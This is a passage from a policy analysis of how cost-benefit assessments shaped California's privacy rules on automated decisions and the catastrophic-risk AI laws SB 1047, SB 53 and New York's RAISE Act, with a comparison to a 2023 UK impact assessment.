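The comparison with alternatives was also flawed. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, signed in August 2025, lists costs of $4.8 billion for the final rules and $7.8 billion for what appears to be the less strict alternative. The agency had apparently updated the estimate for its own rules but kept the 2024 estimate for the alternative. A reader of the form would conclude that the stricter rules cost less and had almost five times the benefits.

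### Whether the figures caused the narrowing

The cuts fit the idea that the assessment guided them. The agency cut deepest in the rules on automated decisions, which had a high cost and no quantified benefit, and kept most of the audits, which had a quantified benefit as well as a cost. Board members also paid attention to the estimates. IAPP's *CPPA board tees up new consultation on draft ADMT, cybersecurity audit* reports that board member Drew Liebert asked for further economic analysis if the staff moved an audit deadline by a year. When the board adopted the rules, the agency's director, Tom Kemp, pointed out that the projected cost had fallen from $10 billion to $4.8 billion, according to IAPP's *CPPA board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules*.

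But the agency had other reasons to retreat. State law gave it one year to finish or start again, and the risk assessments raised constitutional doubts (National Law Review, 2025). In August 2024 a federal appeals court had blocked a California law that made online companies write reports on risks to children, because it probably violated the companies' freedom of speech. Governor Gavin Newsom also wrote to the agency in April 2025, warning of unintended consequences and high costs.

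Opponents used the figures selectively. One comment submitted to the California Privacy Protection Agency cites the assessment's count of more than 52,000 businesses in urging the agency to withdraw the rules. CalChamber (2025) criticized the assessment and also argued that the agency had exceeded its legal powers and intruded on those of the governor and the legislature, an objection that a better assessment would not have answered.

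In *FSOR Appendix B*, its replies to comments, the California Privacy Protection Agency says it revised the rules on automated decisions to "simplify implementation for businesses at this time". That is a concern about cost, but the agency did not claim that costs exceeded benefits, and by its own figures they never came close. If the board had been weighing the two totals, an error that inflated the benefits tenfold would have mattered a great deal, and somebody would have had to fix it. It seems more likely that opponents used the published cost as a respectable number to repeat, and the agency used it to show that it had listened.

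The estimate had some effect, though a lopsided one. People quoted the $3.5 billion cost because it was large, came early and was easy to understand. The estimated benefits came later, depended on a chain of assumptions, and did not include gains to the people the rules on automated decisions were meant to protect. Even after the cuts, FPF (2025), a privacy think tank, described the new duties as extensive.

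### The catastrophic-risk laws

California's legislature passed SB 1047, the first major American bill on catastrophic AI risk, in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September and signed a milder law, SB 53, a year later. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it, and they passed the amendments in early 2026.

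| Measure | Harm that counts | Who has the main duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train |
| SB 53 | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with more than $500 million in yearly revenue |
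| RAISE Act as passed | Death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage | Developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation |
| RAISE Act as amended | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |

All of them also count only certain kinds of events, such as a model helping with biological or chemical weapons or committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight.

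Legislators gave no reason in any of these texts for setting thresholds of 50 people, 100 people or $1 billion. If a life is valued at $10 million, 100 deaths are equivalent to $1 billion in damage, so New York's original thresholds were consistent with each other. California's were not, because 50 deaths are equivalent to only half the property damage it requires. New York then adopted California's numbers. Hochul said that two leading technology states should have a common standard, which is a good reason to copy a threshold but doesn't show that the threshold is right.

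California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly require disclosure. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes both laws as requiring large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for dangerous abilities and what precautions they take when a model has them. California requires developers to report an incident that threatens imminent death or serious injury within 24 hours, and New York gives them 72 hours to report safety incidents. The framework requirement makes companies publish some of their reasoning about catastrophic risk, but neither law requires them to estimate its probability.

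SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring developers to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In American negligence law, a test from a 1947 case compares the burden of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by the loss. This is the break-even formula applied to one company. After a disaster, a court might have had to decide what probability the developer should have assumed, which the legislators had left open. The RAISE Act as passed barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that clause.

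### What legislators and others estimated

Legislative committees in California publish an analysis of each bill, and the appropriations committees add an estimate of its fiscal effect. For SB 1047 and SB 53, the estimates mainly covered state spending on new staff, enforcement by the Attorney General, and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. In New York, a bill's sponsor writes a memorandum with a short entry on the cost to state and local government. Neither procedure requires anyone to estimate what companies would pay or what the public would gain.

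Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom in August 2024 that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain and gave no figures for either. OpenAI opposed the bill and warned, also without an estimate, that it could drive engineers and companies out of California.

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute asked several AI chatbots how many hours a company would need to comply with an early version of the RAISE Act. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, or about one employee's work, and fewer hours after that. This is a weak method, because the chatbots had no data from companies that had done the work. Still, it gave others an estimate to criticize, and the legislature had not produced one.

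At $150 an hour, the top of his range is about $420,000 per company, or $4.2 million for ten companies. To justify that cost by preventing the smallest harms that count, at $1 billion each, the law would have to reduce the annual probability of such a harm by about 1 in 240. For a $1 trillion disaster, a reduction of about 1 in 240,000 would be enough. As with the federal reporting proposal, the paperwork is cheap, and nobody has published a convincing estimate of the wider costs.

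In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out the largest models, though smaller ones might be as dangerous, and that no empirical analysis of how AI was developing supported the bill. He sought advice from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University. Their June 2025 report drew lessons from the histories of tobacco, energy and internet security, and recommended disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. SB 53 follows much of this advice.

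The report is the closest thing to an impact analysis behind any of these laws. The experts explained why they preferred disclosure and considered the advantages and defects of using computation as a threshold, but they did not estimate costs or the probability of a disaster. On the most extreme risks, they wrote that they were uncertain whether the warnings were right, and that inaction would be extremely costly if so. That is true of any possible catastrophe, and it doesn't help a legislator choose between SB 1047 and SB 53.

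### A British study before any bill

Officials can study the options for regulating AI before a legislature has anything to vote on, as the British government did in March 2023, when it published an impact assessment with its white paper on AI. The assessment compared doing nothing, asking existing regulators to apply common principles (with or without a legal duty to consider them), and setting up a central AI regulator with new legislation. Its preferred option was to rely on existing regulators.

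The UK government's early study of the options was based on a policy that paid little attention to catastrophic risk. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) write in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that a July 2022 government paper asked regulators to focus on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks" and to regulate the use of AI, not the technology. ChatGPT came out four months later. The government then set up an institute to study the dangers of advanced AI but did not regulate its development. The next government promised to do so but had not yet done it when Ritchie and colleagues wrote. Studying the options early therefore did not keep the government from studying the wrong risk.

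### Whether later rules will need an analysis

Rules made under the state laws could still need an impact assessment. In California, SB 53 applies directly to companies, so agencies have few rules to write. The Office of Emergency Services may decide which federal reporting rules count as equivalent to the state's, but that would lower costs and is unlikely to have the $50 million impact that would require an assessment. The Department of Technology will recommend changes to the law's definitions, and the legislature will decide on them, again without having to publish an assessment.

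The privacy agency counted both costs and benefits toward the $50 million threshold, as OIRA does for the federal threshold, so even an inexpensive rule to prevent a catastrophe could need a full assessment.

New York is more promising than California. The amended RAISE Act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services and lets it write rules. Under the State Administrative Procedure Act, an agency that proposes a rule generally has to publish a regulatory impact statement, whatever the rule costs. The statement must cover the need for the rule, its benefits, the studies the agency relied on, the alternatives and the costs to companies. If the agency can't give the full costs, it has to publish its best estimate and explain what is missing.

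The agency can describe the benefits in words, so the office could meet this duty without giving any probability of disaster. But it would have to name the studies it relied on and explain how it used them, so outsiders could check whether it had looked at forecasts of catastrophe at all. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents that companies report. New York could use those summaries as evidence for its own rules.

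### The four questions

1. **Was an analysis required?** Yes for California's privacy rules, because their impact exceeded $50 million. No for SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, since legislators wrote them. New York will generally have to publish one for any rules under the RAISE Act.
2. **Did it state assumptions about the probability of a catastrophe, the loss, and how far the rule would reduce the risk?** Not about a catastrophe. For ordinary cybercrime, the privacy agency did publish the expected losses and a 12.6% reduction, which neither the European Commission nor BIS had done for the harms its AI rules addressed. The catastrophic-risk laws set a minimum loss and are silent on the other two quantities.
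3. **Did outsiders contest those assumptions?** Yes, for the privacy rules, and in more detail than for any federal measure. Genest and Williams recalculated the growth of cybercrime and challenged both percentages. The dispute over SB 1047 was about which models it covered and what it would do to the industry, and it included no official estimate.
4. **Did the measure change as a result?** The privacy rules became much narrower, and the published cost helped their opponents, along with legal doubts, a deadline and the governor's letter. The agency left the main error in its benefits uncorrected. Newsom's veto and New York's amendments changed the catastrophic-risk laws, but neither followed from a dispute over an analysis.
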